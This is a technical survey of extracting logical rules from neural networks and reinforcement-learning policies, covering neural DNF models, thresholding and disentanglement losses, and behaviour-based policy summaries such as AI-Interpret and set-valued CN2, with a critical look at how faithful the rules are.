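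A full subset search can extract rules that exactly describe a single threshold unit with yes-or-no inputs. In larger networks, hidden units usually output values between off and on, so rules that treat them as simply on or off can give different answers from the network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after ordinary training leaves an irreducible fidelity gap, which is too strong a claim for the single-unit case. An alternative is to design the network so that its units end up close to logical ANDs and ORs.

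### A node that can act as AND or OR

Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, introduced a node of this kind. Its inputs run from −1, meaning no, to 1, meaning yes. With weights w and inputs x, it computes

output = tanh(sum of w × x + β), where β = δ × (largest |w| − sum of all |w|).

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 without changing its sign, and an output above 0 counts as yes. The node acts like an AND when δ = 1 and like an OR when δ = −1.

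To see why, call an input "right" if its sign matches the sign of its weight, and "wrong" otherwise. A right input adds the size of its weight to the sum, and a wrong one subtracts it. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the total inside the tanh simplifies to

- for an AND node: (largest weight) − 2 × (combined weight of the wrong inputs)
- for an OR node: 2 × (combined weight of the right inputs) − (largest weight)

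If all the non-zero weights have the same size, a single wrong input makes the AND node's total negative, and a single right input makes the OR node's total positive. The nodes are then exact logical gates. A negative weight stands for NOT, and an input with zero weight has no effect.

An AND node with unequal weights can return yes even when one input is wrong. If the weights are 3, 1 and 1, and an input with weight 1 is wrong, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the node still returns yes. In their work on policies, Baugh and colleagues show that using the smallest non-zero weight in β instead of the largest would prevent this by lowering the total by 2, to −1. They found this stricter version harder to train.

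A *neural DNF* has a layer of AND nodes followed by a layer of OR nodes. Training starts with δ close to 0, where the nodes are ordinary weighted sums, and gradually raises its size to 1, because a network that starts with the full bias may fail to learn any rules. In the Blackjack experiments described below, δ starts at 0.1, grows by 10% every ten updates after an initial delay, and reaches full size after about 340 updates.

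After training, a program converts the network into rules:

1. *Pruning* sets a weight to zero if this lowers performance by no more than a small allowance.
2. *Thresholding* picks a cut-off, sets all smaller weights to zero and changes the rest to 6 or −6, keeping their signs. The value 6 is large enough to make tanh almost exactly 1.
3. A second round of pruning removes any connections that thresholding wrongly strengthened.
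4. Each remaining AND node becomes a term, and each OR node joins its terms into a rule.

An OR node can also put a negative weight on a term, which then enters the DNF as an OR of its negated literals.

### What thresholding loses

Cingillioglu and Russo first tested the design on a puzzle with symbolic inputs, where the program had to learn which small patterns to look for in a graph. The patterns averaged 37 conditions at medium difficulty and 51 at the hardest level. Median accuracy was 100% at both levels before thresholding and 99% after. FastLAS, a program that searches for logical rules directly, solved the easy level but had not finished the medium one after 16 hours. When 15% of the training inputs in the easy puzzle were wrong, thresholding raised accuracy from 89% to 100%, probably by removing connections that fitted the noise.

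Networks trained on images were much harder to translate. The network had to recognise relations between shapes, such as whether two shapes were the same, and was tested on shapes absent from training. A version with extra hidden layers learned all four tasks together from 5,000 images with 99% accuracy, which thresholding reduced to 92%. With 1,000 images, thresholding reduced accuracy from 99% to 55%. On the hardest task alone, with 5,000 images, accuracy was 96% before thresholding and 51% after, about as good as guessing.

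Problems with several classes also require exactly one class to be true. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) explain in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* that the usual training method for classifiers doesn't ensure this. Suppose the raw outputs for three classes are −2, 1.5 and 3. A classifier picks the third because it is largest, and training rewards it for widening the gap. But a logical reading treats every output above 0 as true, so the second and third classes are both true.

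Their remedy, *neural DNF-EO* (for "exactly one"), adds a fixed layer, removed after training, in which each class is true only if all the others are false. This pushes the OR nodes below it towards giving a single yes. On a dataset of bird species described by attributes such as bill colour, the trained network selected exactly the right species every time, even with all 200 included. The task was easier than it sounds because the experimenters had first given all the birds of a species the same attributes.

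The extracted rules also had a perfect Jaccard index of 1 with up to 20 species, meaning that they selected only the correct species. The index is lower if the rules select others as well, and it fell to 0.93 with 25 species, 0.64 with 50, and 0.23 with 200. Pruning and retraining had lowered the 200-species network's performance by only about five points, so thresholding caused nearly all of the loss.

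The logical bias can also harm learning before the network is translated. On a task with 22 kinds of anomaly in written reports, a neural DNF reached an F1 score of about 0.45 while δ was small. The score fell once δ passed about 0.5 and ended at 0.09. An ordinary network scored 0.55.

### Splitting one node into several terms

Thresholding loses information because it gives every surviving weight the same size. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, illustrate this with an AND node whose five weights are −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. If the cut-off is below 2, all five weights survive, and the node becomes one long term:

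NOT a1 AND NOT a2 AND NOT a3 AND a4 AND NOT a5.

But by the formula for an AND node, the node's total is 6 minus twice the combined weight of the wrong inputs, so it returns yes exactly when that combined weight is below 3. Both a1 and a5 must be right, since each has a weight of 6. One of a2, a3 and a4 can be wrong, because each has a weight of 2, but two can't, because their combined weight is 4.

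A set of inputs that a term can safely leave out is an *exclusion set*. Its combined weight must be less than half the largest weight. The largest exclusion sets here are a2 alone, a3 alone and a4 alone, which give three terms:

- leaving out a2: NOT a1 AND NOT a3 AND a4 AND NOT a5
- leaving out a3: NOT a1 AND NOT a2 AND a4 AND NOT a5
- leaving out a4: NOT a1 AND NOT a2 AND NOT a3 AND NOT a5

They match the node on all 32 combinations of inputs when joined with OR. The single long term returns yes on one combination instead of four. Raising the cut-off above 2 doesn't help, because it leaves only NOT a1 AND NOT a5, which returns yes on eight combinations.

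The same reasoning works for any AND node with yes-or-no inputs. If every input outside an exclusion set has the right value, the wrong inputs don't have enough weight to make the total negative. Smaller exclusion sets produce longer terms that the DNF doesn't need. This *disentanglement* is similar to the older subset search, but the special bias makes the condition simpler to check.

The table gives F1 scores on ten datasets and how much F1 each translation method lost. The last four datasets describe how genes switch one another on and off, and their logical rules are known.

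| Dataset | Network | Disentangled rules | Loss from thresholding | Loss from disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.765 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Car | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Thale cress genes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
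| Budding yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Mammalian genes | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Disentangling lost less than thresholding on every dataset except Covertype. The scores and losses come from separate tables in the paper, which are inconsistent for breast cancer and Covertype, so small differences on those two datasets mean little. For Car and Covertype, only the AND layer became logical rules, and the network's weights still turned the terms into class probabilities.

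The rule sets were fairly short. The diabetes rules averaged 28 terms, while a decision tree trained on the same data had 31,394 branches and scored one point higher. However, the tree's branches cover both classes, and its average depth of 22 suggests it would have been much smaller with stricter limits.

An exact translation can still be awkward. One of the printed rules for budding yeast has five terms of four literals each, one for every way of choosing four of five conditions. The same rule could be written in one line as "at least 4 of these 5". The problem gets worse quickly as nodes gain inputs. A node with one weight of 6 and twenty weights of 0.3 returns yes when the heavily weighted input and at least 11 of the others have the right values, and its DNF has 167,960 terms. Baugh and colleagues found that the running time grew exponentially with the number of inputs, and they limited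 each run to three minutes.

Disentangling also makes only the AND nodes exact, since it needs inputs of exactly −1 or 1. The OR nodes receive the AND nodes' outputs, which can lie between those values. In one example, two AND nodes output −0.52 and 0.54, and the OR node above them returns yes. Rounding those outputs to −1 and 1 keeps both AND nodes' answers the same but changes the OR node's answer to no. In experiments, splitting the OR nodes as well worked worse than thresholding them.

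In-between values can also leave unnecessary rules in a network. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes a related network that kept 11 rules when four were enough to classify the data perfectly. With continuous inputs, a redundant rule can move the network's numerical output slightly closer to the correct label, so pruning keeps it.

### From classes to actions

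A neural DNF-EO can represent a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but it can't represent one that chooses at random. Baugh and colleagues designed *neural DNF-MT* to handle both. It keeps the layer of AND nodes but replaces the final tanh with an activation called *mutex-tanh*. If d is an action's raw output, then

mutex-tanh = 2 × (e^d / sum of e^d over all actions) − 1.

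The fraction is the *softmax*, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities that sum to one. Mutex-tanh rescales these probabilities to the range from −1 to 1 that the rest of the network uses. Adding 1 to its output and halving the result recovers the probabilities. Raw outputs of −2, 1.5 and 3 give probabilities of 0.5%, 18.1% and 81.3%.

These probabilities sum to one, but the second and third raw outputs are still both above 0, so a logical reading would select two actions. Four extra penalties during training make the network easier to translate:

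- The first pushes any predicates that the network invents towards −1 or 1.
- The second pushes the weights of the OR nodes towards −6, 0 or 6.
- The third pushes the outputs of the AND nodes towards −1 or 1.
- The fourth compares each action's softmax probability with (tanh(d) + 1)/2, the probability suggested by that action's raw output alone.

In the example, the second action has a probability of 18% according to the softmax, but 95% judging by its raw output alone. The fourth penalty reduces the gap between the two figures. If the best policy always takes one particular action in each state, the penalty leaves only one raw output above 0. The rest of the training uses PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an ordinary second network that estimates how good each state is and is left out of the extracted policy.

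For a deterministic policy, the program thresholds both layers and writes the result in Answer Set Programming (ASP), a logic programming language. Once every weight is −6, 0 or 6, the rules and the network provably give the same answers, so any error must come from an earlier step. For a stochastic policy, the program thresholds only the AND nodes. It then writes one line in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, for each combination of true and false terms that can occur. Each line gives the probability of every action.

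A corridor with four squares, numbered 0 to 3, illustrates the difference. The controls for left and right are swapped on square 1. If the agent can see which square it is on, the extracted policy is "left on square 1, right everywhere else", which reaches the goal in the minimum three steps. If it can see only the walls beside it, squares 1 and 2 look the same. One policy extracted in this setting goes left 58% of the time and right 42% of the time when there are no walls beside it. Policies of this kind took 9.6 steps on average, compared with 9.3 for the networks they came from.

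A longer corridor shows a weakness in the method. The agent starts on square 7, the goal is square 3, and the controls are swapped on squares 5 to 8. The extracted policy goes right on squares 5, 6 and 7 and left everywhere else, which is optimal from the usual start. But an agent placed on square 8 would try to go left, move to square 9 instead, step back to 8, and repeat forever. In deterministic tasks, pruning checks only that the agent's usual path stays the same, so it would not detect a change in behaviour on square 8.

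### Blackjack, Taxi and Door Corridor

In Blackjack, the agent sees its own total, one of the dealer's cards and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. It then chooses whether to take another card. Baugh and colleagues compared each policy with a textbook strategy. The last column shows the share of states in which a policy's most likely action differs from the one in that strategy.

| Policy | Average return per game | Win rate | Differs from reference |
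|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook reference | −0.050 | 42.9% | – |
| Ordinary network | −0.057 | 42.8% | 15.9% |
| Neural DNF-MT | −0.068 | 42.2% | 20.0% |
| Extracted ProbLog rules | −0.099 | 40.8% | 27.9% |

The extracted rules lost about 10 units per 100 games, while the network they came from lost 7. Their divergence from the reference was 7.9 points higher, so on average the translation must have changed the most likely action in at least 7.9% of states. The experimenters traced the change to thresholding. In these runs they had switched off the third penalty, which pushes the AND nodes towards clear outputs.

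The rules were also far too long to read as a whole. One example has 37 terms and 201 lines of probabilities, and each line depends on which terms are true. A single term is clear, such as "the hand is 20, there is no usable ace, and the dealer's card is not an ace, 9 or 10", but its effect on the action is much harder to see because it depends on the other 36. The program was also slow, taking about two seconds per game, so the returns in the table come from the thresholded network, whose probabilities match the rules to three decimal places.

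In Taxi, the agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off at a hotel. A single number from 0 to 499 encodes the positions of the taxi, the passenger and the hotel. Baugh and colleagues couldn't find settings that let neural DNF-MT learn this task directly, so they trained an ordinary network and then trained neural DNF-MT to reproduce its action probabilities, a process called *distillation*. The extracted rules are therefore a hypothesis about the ordinary network, which is the source model.

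Distillation worked well by average return. When actions were drawn at random from the policy, the ordinary network scored 7.55, the distilled network 7.42 and the extracted rules 7.60. But when the processed networks always took their most likely action, they failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. The rules are close to unreadable because they refer to states by number, and the numbers have no useful meaning. One printed term consists of well over a hundred conditions of the form "the state is not 4" and "the state is not 6".

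Door Corridor gave the best results. The agent sees the three-by-three block of squares in front of it and has to turn right, open three doors and walk to the goal. An *encoder*, a small network placed before the AND nodes, turns this view into 16 invented predicates. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a network that solved the task, and 25 of those networks were translated into ASP programs that also solved it in the minimum eight steps. The penalties that made translation possible also reduced the chance that training would succeed.

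The one failed translation had the same cause as the earlier losses. In the network, the node for the action "toggle", which opens doors, had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three terms. In one state, only the term with weight 0.76 was true, and because 0.76 is less than half of 4.33, the node's output was false. After thresholding, all three weights were 6, so any one true term was enough, and the rules selected both "toggle" and "turn right" in that state.

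A success rate of 25 out of 26 is impressive, but the corridor never changes, so a program that solves it in eight steps has matched the network on at most eight different views. How well the rules match the network on other views is unknown.

### Putting edited rules back into the network

The ASP translation also works in reverse. A literal becomes a weight of 6 or −6, an absent literal becomes 0, and the resulting network gives the same answers as the rules. Someone can edit the rules and load them back into the network without training. This is useful partly because the network runs much faster than the ASP program. In Door Corridor, the ASP program took about 25 milliseconds per attempt, while the network took about 0.01 milliseconds when running eight copies of the task at once.

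To test this, Baugh and colleagues changed how the corridor ends. In one variant the agent has to stop in front of the goal and toggle it, and in the other it has to stand on the goal and toggle. They edited one of the extracted policies by hand for each variant. The policy for the first variant is

- turn right: a5 AND a8
- forward: NOT a1 AND a2
- toggle: a3 OR (a1 AND NOT a3 AND a12)

where a1, a2 and so on are the encoder's invented predicates. Both edited policies solved their variants in the minimum number of steps, first as rules and then as networks. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed both variants without retraining.

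The comparison with the ordinary network is uneven, because the people editing the rules knew how the task had changed and the ordinary network was given no information about the change. The test still shows that a person can make a specific, correct change to a learned policy, which would be very hard to do by adjusting an ordinary network's weights. The edit worked because the encoder's predicates already distinguished the relevant situations. If the goal and a closed door had produced the same 16 values, no edit to the rules could have made the agent treat them differently.

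### Predicates without names

The edited policy is short, but readers can't follow it without knowing what predicates such as a1 and a12 mean. The encoder's predicates are outputs of a small neural network, rounded to yes or no. Baugh and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for a minimal set of raw observations, such as a door on a particular square, that defines each predicate. The search may find no definition, and the definitions they print are only one possible set. A definition that fits the views seen in one corridor might also fail in another. On the Covertype data, the rules from the disentangling study also use predicates produced by a network, and a typical term is "NOT a6 AND a27 AND NOT a57".

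For numerical inputs, Baugh and colleagues propose learning thresholds instead, in the same study that introduced disentanglement. Each predicate compares one feature x with a learned threshold t:

predicate = tanh((x − t) / T).

The *temperature* T falls during training from as high as 1 to as low as 0.1. If x is 0.2 above the threshold t, the predicate's value rises from 0.20 at a temperature of 1 to 0.96 at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to true. After training, the predicate means "x is greater than t". Every predicate has a definition that a person can read without further search.

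A readable definition may not be a sensible one. The example rules for breast cancer include the conditions "feature 0 > −269.8" and "feature 0 > 186.8". In the dataset's usual column order, feature 0 is the patient's age and feature 1 is body-mass index. If the experimenters kept that order and the original units, one of the three printed terms is true for anyone older than −270, no older than 187, and with a body-mass index of at most 58.7. That term would cover practically every patient and make the other two irrelevant, so a reader could see from the rule that the network had learned almost nothing.

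*BoolXLLM* (2026) tries to make thresholds more meaningful by asking a language model to suggest them. The model receives each feature's name, description and units, along with the prediction task, and might propose "age > 35" where a standard method produces "age > 36.33". Round numbers are easier to remember and discuss, but like deciles, they can miss the point at which a source model's behaviour changes.

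## Rules that summarise a trained policy from its behaviour

Neural DNF-MT yields rules because its designers built the network for translation. Most trained agents have ordinary networks, but anyone who can run an agent can record what it does. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Run the agent and record each state along with the action it took there.
2. Describe every recorded state with predicates that a person can read.
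3. For each action, fit a DNF that is true in the states where the agent took that action and false in the others.

The method needs no access to the agent's weights, so it works for any agent, including a person. But the predicates limit the rules' fidelity. If 100 recorded states have identical predicate values and the agent turned left in 70 of them, any rule gives the same answer for all 100 and disagrees with the agent at least 30 times. An auditor can calculate this limit before fitting any rules by grouping states with identical predicate values and counting how often the agent took the most common action in each group.

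### Asking a robot when it acts

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, wanted people who work alongside robots to be able to question them, since even someone who can read a robot's control code may learn little from it about how the robot behaves. Their system answers questions such as "When do you do X?" for both hand-written controllers and learned policies. It collects the states in which the robot does X, uses the Quine–McCluskey method to find a minimal Boolean formula that covers them, and turns the formula into a sentence with a template.

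A formula fitted to recorded actions can be wrong about states that the agent has not yet reached. In the grid example, the agent turns left when (L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G) is true, where L means lava ahead, S means the left square is safe and G means the goal is on the left. If the agent has never faced lava with an unsafe square on its left, the record contains six of the eight states, and the shortest formula that fits them is L OR G. In the two missing states, this formula predicts a left turn into an unsafe square, but the agent would turn right.

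### Teams of agents

The problem grows with the number of agents. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rescue team of a drone and two ground vehicles. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle, and removing an obstacle takes both ground vehicles. For each robot, six predicates record whether it has detected or completed each of three tasks. Three robots therefore have 18 yes-or-no values, which can be combined in 262,144 ways. The trained team reached 63 of these combinations.

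They first applied Hayes and Shah's method directly and asked when the drone rescues the victim. The answer had two terms, both of which require the drone to detect the victim. The first also requires that ground vehicle 1 does not detect the fire, and the second that it does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer omits the drone's need for a partner.

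Boggess and colleagues therefore added relevance filters. For each task, someone lists the robots, predicates and joint actions that matter, and the program ignores the rest. The answer is then that the drone and either ground vehicle must both detect the victim. The filters also save time, because the minimiser's running time grows exponentially with the number of predicates. With four rescue robots, the unfiltered version had not finished after an hour, while the filtered version took 31 milliseconds. For a warehouse with 19 robots, the filtered version took about four seconds.

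However, the answer depends partly on the filters. A state counts as a "yes" only if the recorded joint action includes both the drone's rescue and a partner's. If the drone often attempted rescues alone, the program would label those states "no", and the fault would not appear in the explanation. Taking the joint action once in a state is enough for a "yes", so "when" can mean "always" or "occasionally".

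The program uses the same method to answer "Why don't you do X here?" The state in question is the only "yes" example, the states where the robots do X are the "no" examples, and the minimal formula describes how that state differs from the others. To answer "What do you do when…?", the program counts actions and reports the most frequent one.

All of this assumes that someone can observe the whole team at once. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) drops that assumption. Each agent has its own policy, sees only nearby squares and shares no clock with the others, so the record may not show whether task B came before or after task C. The program draws a graph of the tasks whose order is known. It puts conditions whose order is unknown into a separate list, and the final sentence introduces them with "may" instead of "must". The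 table shows the number of conditions in answers to "when" questions, each based on 100 runs. The last column is for a baseline that explains each agent separately and merges the results.

| Domain | Agents | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Baseline conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
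| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The warehouse answer is accurate but useless, because it lists 153 conditions that might matter and none that definitely do. Some "must" conditions also only restate the behaviour being explained. In Boggess and colleagues' example, agents 2 and 4 complete task C only if agent 2 completes task C, agent 4 completes task C, and someone completes task A. Only the last condition is informative, and "must" there means that A came before C in the recorded runs, which doesn't prove that C depends on A.

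### An agent among lava

McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, applied the recipe to a real agent much like the one in the grid example. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid and receives an image of the whole grid as input. It was trained by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will bring. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.9 for a short route, and other steps earn nothing. The researchers trained the agent three times with different random seeds and ran each version on 500 test grids. It reached the goal 97% of the time.

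To learn the rules, they described each state by a 3-by-2 block of squares in front of the agent, where each square contained lava, a wall, the goal or nothing. They used the column-generation learner of Dash and colleagues. It handles only two classes, so they ran it in two stages, first to separate turns from forward moves and then to separate right turns from left turns. Agreement in the table is how often the agent took the action when the term was true.

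| Stage | Term | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn (not forward) | lava ahead | 99% |
| | wall ahead | 58% |
| Right (not left) | wall on the left | 88% |
| | goal on the right | 100% |
| | lava ahead AND lava ahead to the right | 85% |
| | lava ahead AND empty ahead to the right AND empty on the left | 69% |

The rewards explain part of the gap between lava and walls. Stepping into lava ends the episode, while walking into a wall only wastes a step and slightly reduces the bonus. But 42% is a high collision rate for an agent that nearly always reaches the goal, often by a short route.

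A more likely explanation is that the agent gets stuck. After walking into a wall, it is still in the same place and sees the same image. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep walking into the wall until the episode runs out of steps. McCarthy and colleagues report runs in which the agent got stuck until time ran out. If this explanation is right, no successful run contains a collision, and the whole 42% comes from the 3% of runs that failed, about 45 runs. That is quite possible. If the agent turned away from walls 1,000 times overall, 15 stuck runs with 48 collisions each would lower the agreement from 100% to 58%. This remains a guess because McCarthy and colleagues don't break the collisions down by run, but anyone with the data could check it in minutes.

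If the guess is right, the agent handles walls well except in a few positions, and the 58% is mainly a result of counting steps. Counting each distinct state once would stop a few long failures from dominating the score.

The lava rule has the opposite problem, because its score makes the more dangerous fault look smaller. Every exception to the rule is a step into lava, so at 99% agreement the agent does this about once in every hundred times it faces lava.

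The learner kept a term that is wrong 42% of the time because adding it lowers the Hamming loss. For every 100 steps with a wall ahead, the term correctly predicts 58 turns and wrongly predicts 42, so the loss falls by 16. That reduction justifies one extra literal if the penalty on length is small. Because the objective rewards any term that is right more often than wrong, a reader who sees only the rule might think the policy almost always turns at a wall.

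The two first-stage rules also miss many turns. Their accuracy is 80% and their F1 score is 62%. If the F1 score is for turns, the rules correctly predict a turn on about 16% of all steps. The agreement rates then imply that the rules wrongly predict a turn on between 0.2% and 12% of steps, depending on how often the agent faced lava and how often it faced walls. The other errors are missed turns, which make up between a third and 55% of all the turns the agent made. Missed turns are unsurprising because an agent also turns when nothing is in its way but the goal lies to one side, and the goal may well be outside the 3-by-2 block. The network saw the whole grid, so a summary limited to that block can describe how the agent avoids obstacles but not much of how it finds its way.

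The second-stage rules are easy to misread. For example, "wall on the left, so turn right" applies only once the agent has decided to turn. When an agent walks straight along a wall on its left, the term is true at every step, but the agent doesn't turn.

McCarthy and colleagues also suggest feeding such rules back to the agent as constraints. The 58% doesn't matter for that purpose. The rule "wall ahead, so turn" could be a good constraint even though it describes this agent poorly, because walking into a wall never helps.

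### Leaving out what no short formula fits

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) introduced AI-Interpret, which searches for a large part of an agent's behaviour that a short DNF can describe and discards the rest.

Skirzyński and colleagues used a planning game as their test task. A monkey climbs a three-level tree by one of six routes, collecting rewards and penalties hidden at 12 points. Revealing one of these in advance costs $1, and the policy decides which point to reveal next and when to stop. The researchers computed the best policy exactly, but it covers more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, too many to read through.

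The learner inside AI-Interpret is *logical program policies*, a method that Tom Silver and several co-authors published in 2019. Each predicate describes a state and a possible action together, such as "this point is still hidden" or "this point is on the top level". A single DNF can then cover every action, because an action is allowed whenever the formula is true of it. The method works as follows:

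1. Each recorded state with the action taken there is a "yes" example. The same state with an action not taken is a "no" example.
2. A decision-tree learner separates the two, and the paths to its "yes" leaves form a DNF.
3. Each candidate formula gets a score, its *prior* probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the recorded actions.
4. The best few formulas vote on what to do, with weights based on their scores.

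The prior is the probability of a formula before seeing any data. For the monkey game, a probabilistic grammar with 41 basic predicates generated a vocabulary of 14,206 predicates. In such a grammar, each extra construction step multiplies a predicate's probability by the probability of that step, so elaborate predicates tend to be less probable than simple ones.

To calculate the second part of the score, the method assumes that the agent picks at random among the allowed actions. A vague formula that allows three actions in every state gives each recorded action a probability of 1/3, so ten recorded actions together have a probability of 1 in 59,049. A precise formula that allows only the recorded action each time gives them a probability of 1, so it scores higher unless its prior is at least 59,049 times smaller.

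This scoring is fragile. If a formula forbids even one recorded action, that action has probability zero, and so does the whole record. One odd decision that the vocabulary can't describe may therefore rule out every readable formula. AI-Interpret gets around this by removing troublesome demonstrations in groups:

1. It turns each recorded decision into a list of truth values, one per predicate, and clusters similar lists together. Clusters with less than 2.5% of the decisions drop out.
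2. It gives each remaining cluster a value, which is the probability of the best formula for that cluster multiplied by the cluster's share of the data.
3. It fits formulas to all the remaining clusters, first with terms of one predicate, then two, and so on up to five. Only actions that the original policy rates as worse serve as "no" examples.
4. It plays each formula 100,000 times. Among those whose return is close to the best, it picks the one with the fewest predicates.
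5. If that formula earns at least 70% of the original policy's return, the search ends. Otherwise the cluster with the lowest value drops out and the program returns to step 3.

Skirzyński and colleagues ran this method ten times on each of 12 problems, with four patterns of rewards and three amounts of data. It found a formula every time, and the formulas earned 87.3% of the best possible return on average. Logical program policies alone earned 19.5%, mostly because the method found no formula in about three quarters of its runs, and each failure counted as zero. The clustering matters, since discarding random demonstrations instead of clusters raised the return only to 31.1%.

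The table shows the formulas that they later turned into flowcharts to help people plan.

| Where rewards vary most | Return of short formula | Return of best policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | 39.17 | 39.97 | 98% |
| Bottom of the tree | 28.47 | 30.14 | 94% |
| Same at every level | 7.03 | 9.33 | 75% |

When rewards vary most at the top, the strategy is to reveal top-level points until one shows the maximum of 48, then stop. Each of the six points has a one in four chance of holding a 48, so the strategy reveals 3.3 points on average. The 75% in the last row is partly a result of the search ending as soon as a formula passes 70%, and a higher target might have led to a better formula.

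A formula can earn nearly as much return as the original policy while making different choices in many states, so high return does not imply high fidelity. The gap between the two is large here, because on average the program discarded 41% of the recorded decisions and derived the final formulas from the rest. Such differences are acceptable in a planning aid, but the discarded decisions may include the policy's most interesting behaviour. An auditor who wants to know what the policy does should examine the discarded clusters before trusting the formula.

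### Describing how people plan

In the monkey game, the policy was known and the problem was to make it readable. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, used AI-Interpret on people, whose strategies nobody knows in advance. Their program, Human-Interpret, records which points people reveal in the same kind of game and sorts the sequences of clicks into groups. It fits a statistical model to each group and generates sample behaviour from the model. AI-Interpret then finds a DNF for each group. One of their examples is

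(hidden AND on the first level AND NOT all of the first level revealed) OR (hidden AND all of the first level revealed).

A DNF has no memory, but this one can describe a plan with several steps because the revealed points show what the person has already done. The program then rewrites the formula as steps in English: reveal the first level until all of it is visible, then stop or click at random. The second term allows a click on any hidden point, which may mean that people choose at random by then or that the vocabulary lacks the predicate that would explain their choices.

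Human-Interpret found four strategies. Its descriptions were about as easy to understand as those researchers had written by hand, and they covered half of the relevant cases. The earlier manual analysis had produced 79 strategies, so the program seems to find the common ones and miss many rare ones.

### Readable rules that could not finish the level

AI-Interpret tests every formula by running it as a policy before accepting it. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters, though it starts from a different problem. An agent often has several equally good actions and chooses among them arbitrarily, so a learner that tries to reproduce every choice will need far too many rules.

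Their version of CN2 therefore accepts a set of actions for each state, consisting of every action whose probability is at least 90% of the best one's. If an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23, the cut-off is 0.36 and either of the first two counts as correct. The learner scores a rule as

(share of states it covers) × (share of covered states where its action is acceptable − the same share among all states).

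They illustrate this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and a patch of mud near the middle. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. Ordinary CN2 split the grid into several regions, while the set-valued version needed two rules: go right until you reach the edge, then go up. These rules describe a policy the agent would accept, which may not be the one it follows. The rules also led straight through the mud until a second stage of learning added exceptions.

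The main test was a level of a Mario game in which the agent collects red coins and avoids green and blue ones. The network's input is a 10-by-10 block of squares around Mario, and its output is one of five buttons or no button. The learner produced an ordered list of ten rules from 50 recorded episodes. The rules have at most three conditions each, as in "brick at this position and red coin at that one, so go right". Seven of the ten rules, including the default, lead to "jump".

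When these rules controlled Mario, they scored badly. Jumping was most often the best action, so the learner favoured it, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level. Accuracy can hide this failure. For example, if an agent presses "jump" nine times for every press of "right", the rule "always jump" agrees with it 90% of the time but never moves right.

To repair the list, Coppens and colleagues ran the original agent again and noted every state where the rules gave a different action. They assigned each of these states to the rule responsible, added some states that the rule handled correctly, and restarted the learner from that rule. The refined list scored about as well as the original agent over 50 episodes, but it was harder to read. One of the new rules has seven conditions, including that a certain square contains no red coin, blue coin or impassable border. The short list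 remains as an overview, with the refinements nested under its rules, but the policy it describes can't finish the level.

### Why a good description can play badly

Coppens and colleagues blame the learner's objective, which counted every mistake equally even though some mistakes do far more harm than others. A summary can also fail for three other reasons when used as a policy, and these call for different remedies.

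One problem is that the record contains only states that the original agent reached. A competent agent seldom gets into trouble, so the record has few examples of how to get out of it, and the learner's preference for short formulas determines the rules for those states. In one small example, the policy that Baugh and colleagues extracted for a corridor loops forever from a square off the usual path. Retraining on more of the agent's own runs, as in the Mario study, won't necessarily reach these states. It is better to run the rules, query the original agent for its action in each state they reach, and add those actions to the training data.

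Errors also compound once a wrong action takes the agent into unfamiliar states. If the rules make a mistake on 1% of steps and the agent recovers at once, an average of half a step is bad in a 50-step task and one step in a 100-step task. If the agent never recovers, every step from the first mistake onwards is lost. That averages about 11 steps out of 50 and 37 out of 100, so doubling the task's length more than triples the loss. An agreement rate measured one step at a time doesn't show which case applies, so rules for a long task need to be tested by running them from start to finish.

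The third cause is missing predicates. For readability, the original ten Mario rules used only the squares in the upper right quarter of the agent's view. They also could not include conditions of the form "this square does not contain a coin", which the refined rules use. If the agent's choice depended on an enemy behind Mario, rules limited to that quarter could not reproduce that choice, even with more data. McCarthy and colleagues' 3-by-2 block has the same limitation.

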